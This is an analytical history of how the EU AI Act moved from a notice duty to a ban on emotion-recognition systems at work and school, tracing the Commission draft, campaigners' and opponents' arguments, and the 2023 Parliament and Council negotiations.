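# How the EU AI Act came to ban emotion recognition at work and school, 2021–2024

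## Emotion recognition in the Commission's 2021 draft

Emotion recognition systems are computer programs that estimate what people feel from their faces, voices or other bodily signals. The draft AI Act that the European Commission, the EU's executive, published on 21 April 2021 did not ban them at work or school (Global Workplace Law & Policy, *The prohibition of AI emotion recognition technologies in the workplace*, 2025). It would have let employers and schools use them if they told people about it and, in some cases, if the supplier also met a list of technical requirements. The final Act of 2024 bans employers and schools from using them on staff or pupils, and *Recital 44* of its preamble exempts only systems that companies market strictly for medical or safety reasons.

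### How the technology works

A camera, microphone or body sensor records a person, and software reduces the recording to measurements, such as the position of the eyebrows and the corners of the mouth, the pitch and speed of the voice, or the heart rate. A statistical model compares these measurements with its training examples, which are typically recordings that human annotators have labelled "angry", "bored" and so on. It then produces a label or a score, which may be a probability for each emotion or a running figure for something vaguer like "engagement". The system has no access to the feeling itself. It learns which faces and voices annotators called angry, and those people may not have been angry.

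Such products were on sale by 2021. The American company Cogito sold call centres software that analysed voices during a call and prompted agents to slow down or show more empathy. Some schools in Hong Kong used 4 Little Trees, a program that read pupils' emotions through their computers' cameras while they worked.

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021), a staff study that accompanied the draft, takes its example of emotion recognition from border control. Researchers in a project called iBorderCtrl had worked at crossings in Greece, Hungary and Latvia on a system that combined facial recognition with other technologies to detect whether travellers were telling the truth. Uptake among European businesses was probably low. The study cites a 2020 survey of 9,640 companies in which 3% used "sentiment analysis", but this is a rough proxy at best, since the term usually refers to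 software that analyses the tone of written text.

### The procedure and the risk tiers

The April 2021 text was the Commission's proposal, the first step in making an EU law of this type, and had no legal force. The European Parliament, which citizens elect, and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, each settle on a position, usually with many amendments. Their negotiators then work out a single text in private, with the Commission's help, in meetings called trilogues, and both institutions have to approve the result. The AI Act is a regulation, so it applies directly across the EU once adopted, as the European Audiovisual Observatory explained in its notice of the proposal; national parliaments do not have to turn it into national law first.

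The Commission built the draft around levels of risk. Its *Explanatory Memorandum*, which introduces the proposal, distinguishes unacceptable risk, high risk, and low or minimal risk.

- **Unacceptable.** Article 5 prohibited four practices: subliminal manipulation that is likely to cause harm, harmful exploitation of the vulnerabilities of groups such as children, social scoring by public authorities, and live remote biometric identification by police in publicly accessible places, with exceptions. Remote biometric identification means recognising who people are at a distance, which is a different task from reading their emotions.
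- **High.** Suppliers could sell these systems if they met requirements on matters such as data quality, documentation and human oversight. Some were safety components of products like machinery. The Commission listed the rest by use in Annex III, under eight headings that included education, employment, law enforcement and migration.
- **Low or minimal.** Here the draft imposed no special duty and only encouraged voluntary codes of conduct.

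The draft also set a transparency duty alongside these levels, requiring that people be told when certain kinds of AI were in use. It covered chatbots, deep fakes, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation (software that sorts people by traits such as sex or ethnic origin from their bodily data). Recital 70 applied the duty to certain systems whether or not they were high-risk, and Article 52(4) added that giving notice left the high-risk requirements untouched. A single system could therefore carry both sets of obligations, which matters for offices and schools. Commentators often present the duty as a separate level, "limited risk", between high and minimal, but the Civil Liberties Union for Europe's *Recommendations on the Commission's AI Regulation Proposal* (2021) rightly expresses doubt by putting emotion recognition under the heading "Limited risk systems (supposedly)".

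### The provisions on emotion recognition

Article 3(34) of the European Commission's *Harmonised rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)* (2021) defines an emotion recognition system as an AI system "for the purpose of identifying ..." of people from their biometric data. Biometric data are, roughly, data produced by technical processing of a person's bodily or behavioural characteristics. Because the definition depends on a system's purpose, it covers a program that gets emotions wrong most of the time. The word "intentions" extends the definition beyond emotions, for instance to software that guesses whether someone means to steal. The wording was contentious from the start, and Access Now's *Submission to the European Commission's adoption consultation on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) called the draft's definition of emotion recognition inadequate.

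Article 52(2) required users of an emotion recognition system to inform the people exposed to it that it was operating. "User" here means the organisation that runs the system, such as an employer. The article did not require people's consent or give them a right to refuse, to see the resulting score or to learn what the organisation did with it.

The same paragraph exempted biometric categorisation systems from the duty to inform where the law permitted their use to detect, prevent and investigate crime. The exception did not mention emotion recognition, and the Commission did not explain why. Read literally, the draft would have required police to tell a suspect that software was assessing his emotions, but not that software was sorting him by age or ethnic origin.

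Emotion detection also appeared by name in two entries of Annex III. Point 6(b) classified systems as high-risk if law enforcement authorities were to use them "as polygraphs and similar tools or to detect the emotional state" of a person. Point 7(a) did the same for public authorities in charge of migration, asylum and border control. These authorities could have kept using such tools if the tools met the high-risk requirements, but would also have had to inform people.

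Article 71 of the draft set maximum fines of €30 million or 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever was higher, for prohibited practices and for failing to meet the data requirements. The maximum for other breaches was €20 million or 4%.

### The reasons the Commission gave

The European Commission justified the transparency duty by citing "specific risks of manipulation" and said notice would let people "make informed choices or step back from a given situation". Recital 70 instead cites risks of impersonation and deception, which fit chatbots and deep fakes better than emotion recognition. The Commission seems to have written the rationale for those systems and then extended it to emotion recognition. The impact assessment supports this reading, since its table summarising a risk-based law like the one the Commission later proposed lists notice only for chatbots and deep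 fakes.

The draft gives more specific reasons for the police and migration entries. Recital 38 refers to the imbalance of power between law enforcement and the people it deals with, and to the danger that inaccurate or badly tested systems will single people out unfairly. Recital 39 adds that migrants are often vulnerable and depend on the authorities' decisions.

In the impact assessment, the European Commission's staff wrote that emotion recognition and biometric categorisation might seriously infringe privacy and data protection and lead to manipulation. They also reported "serious doubts as to the scientific nature and reliability of such systems", citing only a 2019 article in The Verge, a technology news site. The Commission therefore knew of the scientific objection before it published the draft, but the remedy it chose for most uses, telling people that software is analysing their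 faces, does not make the systems more accurate.

The recitals and the memorandum do not explain why the Commission did not propose a ban on emotion recognition. The closest explanation is in the impact assessment, which discusses other bans that campaign groups had requested, such as those on predictive policing and on AI in border control and the allocation of welfare benefits. Commission staff rejected those bans because they expected the new requirements to make such systems transparent, accurate, non-discriminatory and subject to human oversight, and because the systems could also do some good. It is plausible, though only an inference, that they thought the same about emotion recognition.

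Attention may also have been focused on remote biometric identification. The assessment reports that 28.1% of respondents to a public consultation wanted its use in public spaces never to be authorised, but it gives no comparable figure for emotion recognition.

### A call centre and a school

Two hypothetical systems, both using biometric data as the draft defined it, show what the draft would have meant in practice. In the first, a call centre runs software that scores each agent's mood from their voice and shows the scores to supervisors. In the second, a school points cameras at a class, and software estimates from each pupil's face how attentive and cheerful they are.

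The draft would not have prohibited emotion recognition at work or at school. Its bans on manipulation covered systems that distort someone's behaviour in ways likely to cause physical or psychological harm, and measuring a mood doesn't by itself do that. The ban on social scoring concerned public authorities that rate people's trustworthiness. The ban on live biometric identification applied only to police, and only in publicly accessible places, a term that according to recital 9 does not normally include offices.

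The call centre would have had to inform its agents, and also its callers if the software analysed their voices. The school would have had to inform its pupils.

The draft would have required more than notice for the call centre's system. Point 4(b) of Annex III made AI high-risk if its intended use was "monitoring and evaluating performance and behavior" of people in work relationships. A mood score that supervisors use to judge agents fits that description, although the entry never mentions emotions. According to Recital 36, such systems were classed as high-risk because they can affect careers and livelihoods, perpetuate discrimination, and intrude on workers' privacy. Point 4(a) also covered AI used to evaluate candidates in job interviews, which would have included software that rates applicants' expressions on video.

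High-risk status would have put most of the work on the provider, here the company that sells the software. The Commission's requirements appear in a table that the Council of the European Union used to collect comments in October 2021. Under the draft, training data had to be relevant, representative, free of errors and complete. The provider had to examine the data for possible biases and state its assumptions about what they "are supposed to measure and represent". That last requirement matters especially for emotion recognition, because the provider would have had to write down, for instance, that a raised voice stands for anger. The provider also had to prepare technical documentation before selling the system, build in automatic logs, and give the call centre instructions that stated the expected accuracy and the performance for particular groups of people. People had to be able to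 oversee the system while it ran.

It is hard to judge how much this would have changed. Providers would generally have checked their own compliance, with an outside body required only for remote biometric identification. Recital 49 called for an "appropriate" level of accuracy but set no minimum. A strict regulator might have concluded that no voice-based mood score could pass, while a lenient one might have accepted extensive documentation as enough. The information requirements were meant for the call centre as "user", and under recital 36 workers should in principle not count as users. The agents would have got their information from the notice under Article 52.

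Point 4(b) did not depend on biometric data. If a court had decided that the agents' voice recordings were not biometric data, the duty to inform the agents under Article 52(2) would have lapsed, but the software would have remained high-risk. The classification followed the purpose that the provider declared, however, so point 4(b) would not have covered software sold only to measure customers' satisfaction. Only the duty to inform would then have applied.

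It is less clear whether the draft treated emotion recognition as high-risk in schools than in workplaces. Point 3(b) covered AI for "assessing students in educational and vocational training institutions" and for assessing people in admission tests. Read plainly, that includes software that rates each pupil's attention. But recital 35 refers to access to education and to evaluating people on tests, and it justifies the entry by the power of such systems to shape a person's educational and professional course. An attention score that a teacher glances at during a lesson hardly does that. The employment entry also mentions "monitoring" and the education entry does not, which suggests that the drafters had marks and admissions in mind. However, recital 35 introduces its examples with "notably", so they are not exhaustive, and a recital cannot by itself narrow an article or an annex. If the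 school used the scores for grades or reports, the software would very probably have been high-risk. If it used them only to adjust the lesson, a provider could have argued with some force that notice was enough. Where the high-risk rules applied, the provider also had to give specific consideration to the system's likely impact on children.

For many uses outside the Annex III list, such as a shop that studies its customers' faces, the draft required only that people be told about the emotion recognition. The draft is usually summarised as if this were true of every use. That is explicitly contradicted by the text for police and border authorities, and it is also wrong for the call centre and doubtful for the school. The mistake is understandable, because a search of Annex III for the word "emotional" finds only the entries on police and migration.

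Full compliance would not in itself have made either system lawful. Recital 41 stated that high-risk status did not imply that a use was legal under other EU or national law, and it named tools that detect emotional states as an example. Data protection law continued to apply, and by 2019 the Swedish and French data protection authorities had both used it to object to facial recognition in schools, although those cases concerned identifying pupils rather than reading their moods.

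The draft's weakest point was its assumption that people who are notified can step back. A shopper can leave the shop, but a call-centre agent who walks away risks her job, and a pupil generally has to stay in class. The Commission was aware of this problem in general terms. Article 7 of the draft listed what it had to weigh when adding uses to the high-risk list, including whether people can realistically opt out and whether an imbalance of power or their age makes them vulnerable. Workers and pupils fit that description about as well as anyone. But these criteria could only move a system into the high-risk category. The draft gave the Commission no comparable power to add to the prohibited practices in Article 5, so a ban on emotion recognition at work or school had to come from Parliament and the Council.

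## The case for a ban and the objections to it

Calls for a ban are older than the draft Act. In January 2021 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU and its Council, called for a ban on face biometrics where they could lead to discrimination. It named staff analysis, access to insurance, education and policing, according to Biometric Update's *Council of Europe warns against biometrics-based emotion recognition*.

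### Who asked for what

On 18 June 2021, two months after the Commission published its draft, Europe's data protection authorities asked for a ban on emotion recognition. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees the EU's own institutions. Their *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 5/2021* called the use of AI to infer emotions "highly undesirable" and made an exception only for well-specified uses, "namely for health or research purposes", with safeguards, though its executive summary omits the exception.

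Two campaign groups went further in August 2021. Access Now welcomed the opinion but rejected the health exception, arguing that patients need protection from a pseudoscientific product, though it would still have allowed research into emotions. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of 45 organisations that includes Access Now, proposed no exceptions in its *European Commission adoption consultation* (2021). Its ban would have covered AI that infers a person's "beliefs, preferences, intentions or otherwise inner thoughts" from any kind of data. Read literally, that includes a website that guesses what shoes a visitor might like.

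On 30 November 2021, 114 organisations, including Amnesty International and a union of app drivers and couriers, demanded a ban in *An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights* (2021) and named no exception. An exception returned in an amendment that Access Now dates to May 2022. Access Now led the drafting with EDRi and the European Disability Forum. According to EDRi's *The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act*, the three groups wanted a comprehensive ban with a limited exemption for assistive technologies for people with disabilities. Access Now had argued for a blanket ban nine months earlier, and the Forum's part in the drafting probably explains the change. In April 2023, shortly before Parliament voted, some 75 organisations repeated the demand for a ban in *European Parliament: Make sure the AI act protects peoples' rights!* (2023). They listed no exception but linked to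 the 2022 amendment, so they had probably not dropped the exemption.

A clinic that tracks a patient's depression through his voice would need the health exception, while a device that tells a blind person that her companion is smiling would need the one for assistive technology.

Emotion recognition was a side issue for Reclaim Your Face, a campaign whose main target was facial recognition in public places. In its *Open letter to MEPs* (2022), which ARTICLE 19 and 52 other organisations signed, all three proposed amendments concern remote biometric identification. They would have extended the draft's ban to private companies, covered recorded footage as well as live video, and deleted the exceptions. The signatories mention emotion recognition once, near the end, where they ask members of Parliament "to properly address the risks". In the same sentence they make a stronger demand about discriminatory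 biometric categorisation, asking members to "put a stop to" it. The letter cites the support of over 70,000 EU citizens, but they had backed a campaign against biometric mass surveillance, so their signatures are weak evidence of public demand for a ban on emotion recognition.

Many of the same organisations also pressed for that ban elsewhere. In Fair Trials' *Civil society reacts to EP AI Act draft report* (2022), a coalition welcomed Parliament's improved definition of emotion recognition but objected that the draft still did not ban it. Emotion recognition was still receiving less attention than facial recognition in February 2023, when Marda (ARTICLE 19) and Jakubowska (EDRi) described it as "largely unaddressed" in EDRi's *Emotion (Mis)Recognition* (2023).

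### The inference is unreliable

The campaigners' first argument is that faces and voices do not reliably show what people feel, so software that claims to detect emotions from them will misjudge people, and employers or police will act on the errors. This argument supports a ban rather than a quality standard only if better engineering is unlikely to fix the problem soon.

Marda and Jakubowska explain that much commercial face-reading software rests on the psychologist Paul Ekman's "basic emotion theory", which holds that emotions show on the face in much the same way in every culture, sometimes only as fleeting micro-expressions. They report that in 2019 a group of experts reviewed over a thousand scientific papers on facial expressions and inner states and found no reliable relationship between the two. Access Now quotes that review, by Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues, as concluding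 that the science of emotion is "ill-equipped to support" companies' attempts to read feelings from faces.

Access Now also cites a study by Lauren Rhue, who found that emotion recognition systems assign more negative emotions to Black people. Random errors would partly cancel out over a few hundred calls or lessons, but a bias against one group would keep lowering the same people's scores.

Some of the campaigners' other evidence is weaker. Marda and Jakubowska point to an American programme, begun in 2007, that taught airport security officers to spot deception and fear in travellers' micro-expressions. The US government's audit office questioned whether it worked and called for less funding. This counts against the underlying theory but provides little evidence about software, because the programme used trained people. Access Now quotes a biometrics industry association as saying that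 one cannot infer emotion "from a mathematical template of the face". Taken literally, this refers to the templates that companies use to identify people, whereas emotion recognition software can measure facial movements.

A regulator could accept the good evidence and still prefer a standard to a ban. The review covered faces, so it applies more directly to classroom cameras than to voice scoring in call centres. Access Now concedes that nobody had carried out a comparably comprehensive study of voices. Some more recent research reports high accuracy in recognising emotions from speech, but accuracy in such tests usually means agreement with annotators' or actors' labels, which may be a poor guide to how well a system recognises the emotions of ordinary employees at work.

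The campaigners also disagreed about whether the problem is permanent. Access Now would have allowed exceptions if scientists one day proved that a system worked and did not undermine fundamental rights. EDRi thought no improvement in accuracy could fix the technology, and Marda and Jakubowska wrote that such systems "will never do what they claim to do", which a review of past studies can't establish.

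The case for a standard depends on how strict the standard is. The draft's loose accuracy rule and self-checks would have done little to keep a product that doesn't work off the market. A rule that forbade sales until independent tests had shown that a product worked would, for now, have had nearly the same effect as a ban. The EDPB and EDPS came close to proposing this when they recommended prohibiting AI systems "whose scientific validity is not proven", with polygraphs as their example. Much of the dispute is therefore about who has to prove what before a product can be sold. The stakes also matter, since a wrong guess by a music app does little harm.

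### Telling people does not remove the harm

The Commission's main remedy for most uses of emotion recognition was to require that people be told about it. Access Now replied that notice makes some sense for chatbots and deep fakes, which can harm people by deceiving them, but that the harms of emotion recognition do not come mainly from people's ignorance of it. Notice would not much help the employee in EDRi's example, who faces disciplinary proceedings because she did not show the "right" emotions at work.

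Knowing about the monitoring can even add to the pressure on workers. Access Now describes cameras in Canon's Chinese offices that let only smiling workers into certain rooms. Workers who didn't know about the cameras would have had little reason to smile for them. People who believe that software is scoring their mood have a reason to act cheerful all day, whether or not the scores mean anything.

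All of this shows that notice is not enough, but not that only a ban will do. Notice has some value, because a union cannot contest software it doesn't know about. Legislators could have chosen something between notice and a ban, such as a right to refuse or a rule against using emotion scores in disciplinary decisions. The 114 organisations asked for impact assessments, explanations and a complaints procedure for other AI systems, so they presumably thought these would do some good. EDRi answered that permitting harmful workplace monitoring leaves affected people and campaign groups to seek redress afterwards.

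Access Now criticised the draft as if notice were its only safeguard at work, and so did Marda and Jakubowska. Both overlooked the high-risk entry on monitoring workers. EDRi, however, called the high-risk rules for workplace monitoring "wholly insufficient", saying they were mostly technical requirements for the provider. This is the better objection, because a provider can document its training data perfectly and still have no say in whether a supervisor uses the score to cut someone's bonus.

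### Workers and pupils cannot freely refuse

Under EU data protection law, consent is valid only if people give it freely. EDRi argued that employees' contractual subordination to their employers undermines consent to monitoring. On this view, a call-centre agent's signature on a consent form is weak evidence that the agent agreed freely.

EDRi also wanted a separate prohibition on invasive monitoring in employment and education, the two settings covered by the final Act's ban on emotion recognition. Its reasons were almost entirely about employees. It did not make a separate case for pupils, although it could have argued that most of them are minors and that the school monitoring them also grades them.

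Marda and Jakubowska added that people have no way to disprove what the system reports about them. A call-centre agent accused of hanging up on a caller can ask for the recording, but if the software reports that she felt hostile, the recording can't prove otherwise, and her supervisor may trust the software's score over her word. They thought neurodivergent people were especially at risk of discrimination, because their expressions may not match a developer's idea of how an emotion typically looks.

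It is hard to justify a ban on the basis of unequal power alone. Employers set targets and listen in on calls, and schools impose exams, all without anything like free consent, yet the law mostly regulates these practices rather than banning them. The argument also needs a premise about the practice itself, such as that it is too unreliable or too intrusive. *Recital 44* of the final Act includes such a premise, citing the intrusive nature of the systems together with the imbalance of power.

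In milder cases, such as when a worker chooses to wear a stress monitor that shows the results only to her, her employer's power matters much less. But it is hard to guarantee that the choice is really hers and that the results stay with her. Business Reporter's *The ban of the EU’s AI Act on emotion AI* notes that companies often market these tools as good for users' well-being, while employers and schools can impose them and use them for surveillance. Collective agreements could give workers some of the bargaining power they lack individually, but pupils have no real equivalent.

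### Reading inner states violates freedom of thought

The arguments so far depend on errors, inadequate notice or unequal power. Access Now made another, drawn from the academic Susie Alegre, that emotion recognition violates freedom of thought and opinion. It argued that these rights are absolute, so no benefit can justify interfering with them. EDRi wrote similarly of "cognitive liberty" and warned that the technology coerces even how people think.

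Imagining a system that never errs helps to separate this argument from the others. If a call centre installed one, its report that an agent resented a caller would always be correct. The argument from unreliability would no longer apply, and there would be no racial bias of the kind Rhue found, since a biased reading would be an error. Telling the agent about the system would help her no more than before. Her employer would still have more power than she does, and she could no longer protest that the system was wrong.

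Many jobs require people to be polite whatever they feel, and an agent who resents a caller but treats him well has done her job. A perfect system would reveal her resentment, which today's faulty software cannot reliably do, and her employer could still penalise her for it. This worry grows as the technology improves, even though unreliability becomes less of a concern.

The two arguments are therefore in tension, because software that can't read feelings doesn't intrude by reading them. Access Now admitted that the doubts about accuracy make the question of rights "complex". It answered that a false reading still has real consequences, for example if police detain someone in a crowd because software labelled him aggressive. That is true, but it is an objection to treating people unfairly on bad evidence, which doesn't depend on freedom of thought.

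The claim of an absolute right has several problems. People read each other's emotions constantly, and a manager who notices that an agent is upset violates nobody's rights. Software may differ because it watches everyone all the time and keeps a record, but these differences of degree fit poorly with a right that allows no weighing against other interests. It is also unclear whether momentary irritation counts as a thought. Access Now's most developed argument of this type concerns software that guesses political views from faces: "I can change my political views, but I cannot change my face." This argument does not apply to emotions, because people's expressions change with their moods.

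Exemptions are also a problem for the argument that reading a person's inner state always violates an absolute right. An assistive device that describes a companion's expression to its wearer reads the companion, who may not have agreed to it. If the right were absolute, the device's good purpose would not justify this. The groups that drafted the 2022 amendment evidently did not apply the principle so strictly.

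The EDPB and EDPS were more moderate and wanted to prohibit intrusive forms of AI, especially those that may affect human dignity. They explained this concern for crime-prediction software, which classifies people's future behaviour regardless of their free will, but for emotion recognition they stated only their conclusion. The principle that institutions should not reward or punish people for feelings they do not act on is narrower than an absolute right and seems easier to defend. It would forbid the perfect system in the call centre but allow the assistive device.

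### What opponents thought a ban would cost

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, opposed a ban in September 2023, after Parliament had voted for one. It called most of the criticism "largely misguided" and blamed the movement for a ban on "anti-tech groups", among which it counted Access Now and EDRi. Calling critics anti-tech does not answer the evidence on facial expressions. The Center's complaint that they ignored the potential benefits is more serious.

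According to Business Reporter, Michel Valstar, chief executive of the University of Nottingham spin-off BlueSkeye, was concerned that a broad ban would rule out mostly low-risk uses, such as training doctors to show more empathy. A doctor in training could practise a difficult conversation and get feedback on how she came across, with no effect on her career. This is a good example because none of the campaigners' exceptions would cover it. The software would not treat a patient or assist a disabled person, and a hospital that uses it routinely is not doing research. Restricting the ban to work and education wouldn't obviously help either, since the doctor is at work and in training.

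An article in Euronews (2024) lists other technologies it associates with emotion recognition, eye-tracking and similar data, including rehabilitation tools and social robots for children with autism. Some of these do not need to infer emotions. An eye-tracker that helps a dyslexic reader, for example, only has to detect where the reader is looking. The robots are a harder case, because a robot that teaches a child to recognise emotions may well have to infer the child's own emotions, possibly in a school.

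The European Disability Forum was still calling for a ban in April 2023, according to Agence Europe's *European Disability Forum calls on MEPs to ensure accessibility of artificial intelligence* (2023). A year earlier, it had helped to draft the amendment that included the exemption for assistive uses. Science|Business' *Artificial Intelligence Act restrictions mean make or break* (2023) reported that the proposed restrictions divided start-ups in the field.

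The two sides could agree on most of the examples and still disagree about the law. Supporters of a ban trusted legislators to identify the good uses in advance and exempt them. Valstar's example suggests that they will miss some. But if the law bans only uses shown to be harmful, someone has to prove the harm, and an employee with a bad emotion score is usually in a poor position to do so.

### How far each argument reaches

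If the argument from unreliability is sound, it supports a ban wherever the result matters to someone, including in clinics, shops and police stations, not just at work or school. It would support a ban only on unreliable signals, and only while they remain unreliable.

The inadequacy of notice matters most where the draft offered no other protection, such as in shops and advertising. It matters somewhat less in the call centre, where the high-risk rules would also have applied. On its own, it would justify stronger protection in many places before it would justify a ban in offices.

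If read as an absolute right, freedom of thought would rule out emotion recognition everywhere and permanently, with almost no exemptions. The narrower principle that people should not be punished for their feelings would apply to any institution with power over people, but not to an app that people use for their own purposes.

The argument about unequal power comes closest to matching the law that the EU eventually adopted, because it applies particularly to employees and pupils. But it applies at least as strongly to a suspect in a police interview or an asylum seeker at a border, who can't walk away and may lose their liberty or their chance of protection. Marda and Jakubowska named police and border authorities alongside employers, and EDRi considered emotion recognition "particularly harmful in the migration context", partly because of the imbalance of power. Legislators needed another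 reason, such as public security, to ban emotion recognition at work and school but not in policing or at borders, and the campaigners had not supplied one.

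## How four banned settings became two

The European Parliament started without any ban on emotion recognition. Its co-rapporteurs on the AI Act, who drafted its amendments and later negotiated on its behalf, were Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal. Their draft report of 20 April 2022 proposed a ban on software that predicts whether a particular person will commit a crime, but it changed only the definition of emotion recognition. According to Fair Trials, the new definition used a new category, "biometrics-based data". This closed a possible gap, because EU data protection law counts bodily data as biometric only if they serve to identify someone, and a program can score the mood of a voice without knowing whose it is. Access Now, in *EU Parliament’s Draft Of AI Act*, called the lack of a ban on emotion recognition a "troubling omission".

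### How Parliament arrived at four settings

Ten months later, the plan was still to regulate the technology. Inside Privacy's *A preview into the European Parliament’s position on the EU’s AI Act*, a law firm's summary of leaked drafts, quotes a text of 15 February 2023 that put "emotion recognition systems" on the high-risk list. A draft from January would have required employers to consult workers' representatives, inform the affected employees and obtain their consent before using any high-risk system. Together, these provisions would have let a call centre score its agents' moods with their consent, although campaigners had argued since 2021 that employees cannot freely consent.

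On 27 April 2023 Parliament's political groups agreed on a text that banned emotion recognition in law enforcement, border management, workplaces and education. The ban therefore probably entered the text in the ten weeks after 15 February, but this dating is uncertain. The law firm's list of new prohibitions doesn't include emotion recognition, but the list may be incomplete, since it also omits a ban on biometric categorisation that was in the drafts by 24 February, according to Bertuzzi (2023), in *AI Act*. The high-risk entry doesn't rule out an earlier ban either, because Parliament's final position banned emotion recognition in some settings and classed it as high-risk elsewhere.

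No available account names the person or group that proposed the four settings. Euractiv's *MEPs seal the deal on Artificial Intelligence Act* describes "horse-trading" up to the last moment, but the trade it reports was over other bans. Some negotiators had suggested banning AI tools for general monitoring of people's private communications. They dropped the idea after the European People's Party (EPP), the main centre-right group, opposed it. In return, the EPP had to accept extending the ban on biometric identification from live video to recorded footage, except for serious crimes and with a judge's approval. The article's one sentence on the emotion recognition ban names no sponsor and mentions no concession made in exchange for it.

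Biometric Update's *EU pols divided on AI Act as deadline nears*, which draws on the news site EU Observer, reports that the EPP and some liberals disliked some of the proposed bans, while the Greens and the socialists were more favourable. A reasonable guess, based on their attitudes to bans in general, is that they divided similarly over emotion recognition, especially over its use by police, since the EPP had a strong law-enforcement wing.

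Education, employment, law enforcement and migration were four of the eight headings in the Commission's high-risk list, and emotion detection already appeared by name under two of them. Parliament's negotiators may have picked the headings under which institutions have the most power over individuals and proposed banning emotion recognition in each.

### The votes of May and June 2023

The internal market and civil liberties committees adopted the text on 11 May 2023 by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions. The EPP opposed the ban on biometric identification, so the committees voted on that ban separately and kept it by 58 votes to 10, with 36 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs ready to negotiate on artificial intelligence framework with EU Council*. The EPP tried again in the full Parliament on 14 June with amendments that would have let police use live facial recognition in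 exceptional cases. Members rejected all of them, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs adopt their position*. They then adopted the whole position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions.

Neither report mentions a separate vote on emotion recognition. That is weak evidence that the groups agreed on the ban, because they had promised in April not to table alternative amendments. Only the EPP had kept some freedom to do so, on the use of biometric identification on recorded footage. Still, the lack of any mention suggests that nobody thought the emotion recognition ban was worth breaking the deal over.

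Parliament's amendment prohibited the sale and use of AI systems to infer people's emotions "in the areas of law enforcement, border management, in workplace and education institutions". Parliament's official summary of the vote, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, lists the same four settings. The amendment had no exception for medical or safety purposes, or for the assistive devices that campaigners had wanted to exempt.

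Under Parliament's ban, a shop could still have analysed its customers' faces, and an advertiser could have tested which commercial made viewers smile. Some accounts wrongly describe the ban as much broader. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU ban for AI social-scoring and biometric profiling* (2023) reported a vote for a "full ban" on AI for emotion recognition, among other things, and a German journalist later called Parliament's ban "near-complete". In May, EDRi's *EU Parliament sends a global message to protect human rights from AI* (2023) more accurately welcomed a ban on "many" emotion recognition systems.

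Parliament wanted to classify the remaining uses as high-risk, a much stricter approach to shops and advertisers than the Commission's proposal that they inform people. But it also specified that a system on the high-risk list would count as high-risk only if it posed a significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. EDRi objected that developers would in effect decide this for themselves. According to Computer Weekly, however, the technology trade association CCIA Europe thought Parliament had abandoned the law's risk-based structure by extending the lists of banned and high-risk uses so far.

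### What the member states wanted

The Council had unanimously adopted its position, called the general approach, on 6 December 2022. It contained no ban on emotion recognition and would have let police and border authorities use the technology as a high-risk system, much as in the Commission's draft.

*Council of EU*, the European Commission's summary of the general approach, describes the duty to inform people about emotion recognition as "newly added", but the Commission's 2021 draft already included it. The Council added an exception for law enforcement, which appears in a later list of the exceptions it introduced. This exception would have freed police from the draft's requirement to notify suspects.

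Parliament and the Council disagreed most over emotion recognition by police and at borders. Parliament wanted to ban it in both settings, while the Council wanted to allow it and exempt police from the notice requirement.

### The presidency's two solutions

Negotiations began on the evening of Parliament's vote. Spain took over the Council's rotating presidency in July 2023 and began negotiating for the member states. After two more trilogues, in July and early October, the hardest questions were still unresolved.

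The earliest known document that reduces the four settings to two is the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note that the Spanish presidency sent to the member states' ambassadors on 17 October. The presidency proposed a package. Parliament would give up some of its additional bans, and the practices that came off the list would become high-risk, possibly with extra safeguards such as oversight at EU level. For emotion recognition the note sketches two solutions:

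- **Solution 1** would have kept all four settings but banned only specific uses in each. It would have excluded the screening of groups and crowds, and exempted "authorised medical and safety reasons", such as detecting fatigue, as well as "possibly beneficial use cases".
- **Solution 2** would have banned specific uses only in workplaces and education institutions. Emotion recognition by police and border authorities would have stayed high-risk, "as in the Council’s mandate".

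The final law covers the settings in solution 2, and its medical and safety exception matches part of solution 1. It left out the other parts of solution 1. An exemption for beneficial uses might have covered Valstar's example of empathy training for doctors. Excluding crowds from the ban would have let police scan a demonstration for anger even if the ban had still covered policing, so solution 1 was not obviously stricter on police.

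In the same note, the presidency called biometric categorisation and predictive policing important tools for law enforcement and argued for narrower bans on them for that reason. It may have had the same reason in mind for emotion recognition, but it did not say so, and it did not write that police needed to read people's emotions or that the technology worked.

The note also raised the possibility of having an outside body check emotion recognition systems before sale. The presidency wanted any compromise to cover only biometric data, not Parliament's "biometrics-based data". This restriction would have mattered less than it seems, because the Council's definition of biometric data was already broader than the one in data protection law.

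By early November Parliament's own negotiators were working with a ban on emotion recognition in two settings, work and education. On 3 November the co-rapporteurs' offices circulated a compromise text. ID Tech Wire's *Compromise AI Act Would Drop Biometric Ban* (2023), citing Euractiv, reports that Parliament would accept live facial recognition by police under strict conditions, such as limiting it to a list of serious crimes and normally requiring a judge's approval. In exchange Parliament would get a longer list of bans than the Commission had proposed, including the one on emotion recognition. Biometric Update's *EU considers some remote biometric identification in a trade-off for prohibitions* describes the same exchange but also relies on Euractiv, so the two articles amount to one source.

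This account shows what Parliament was to gain compared with the Commission's draft. But compared with its own June position, Parliament had conceded on facial recognition and lost half of the emotion recognition ban. The articles do not report what, if anything, it got in return for giving up that half. According to Euronews, Tudorache had told reporters in June that Parliament had gone further than the Commission "by taking away the exclusions for law enforcement".

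### The trilogue of December 2023

Negotiators scheduled nine closed technical meetings between 7 November and 4 December, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, European Parliament and Council negotiators hold more technical meetings* (2023). On 1 December the ambassadors approved a revised mandate for the Spanish presidency.

The decisive trilogue began on Wednesday 6 December. The first session lasted 22 hours and produced a provisional agreement on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT. The negotiators resumed on Friday after a break, with the bans and police uses still unsettled. Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions* reported that the Council was prepared to make concessions on the list of bans but wanted to yield as little as possible where security was at stake. A ban at work and school was a small concession by that standard.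 The negotiators reached a deal late on Friday, after 36 hours of talks.

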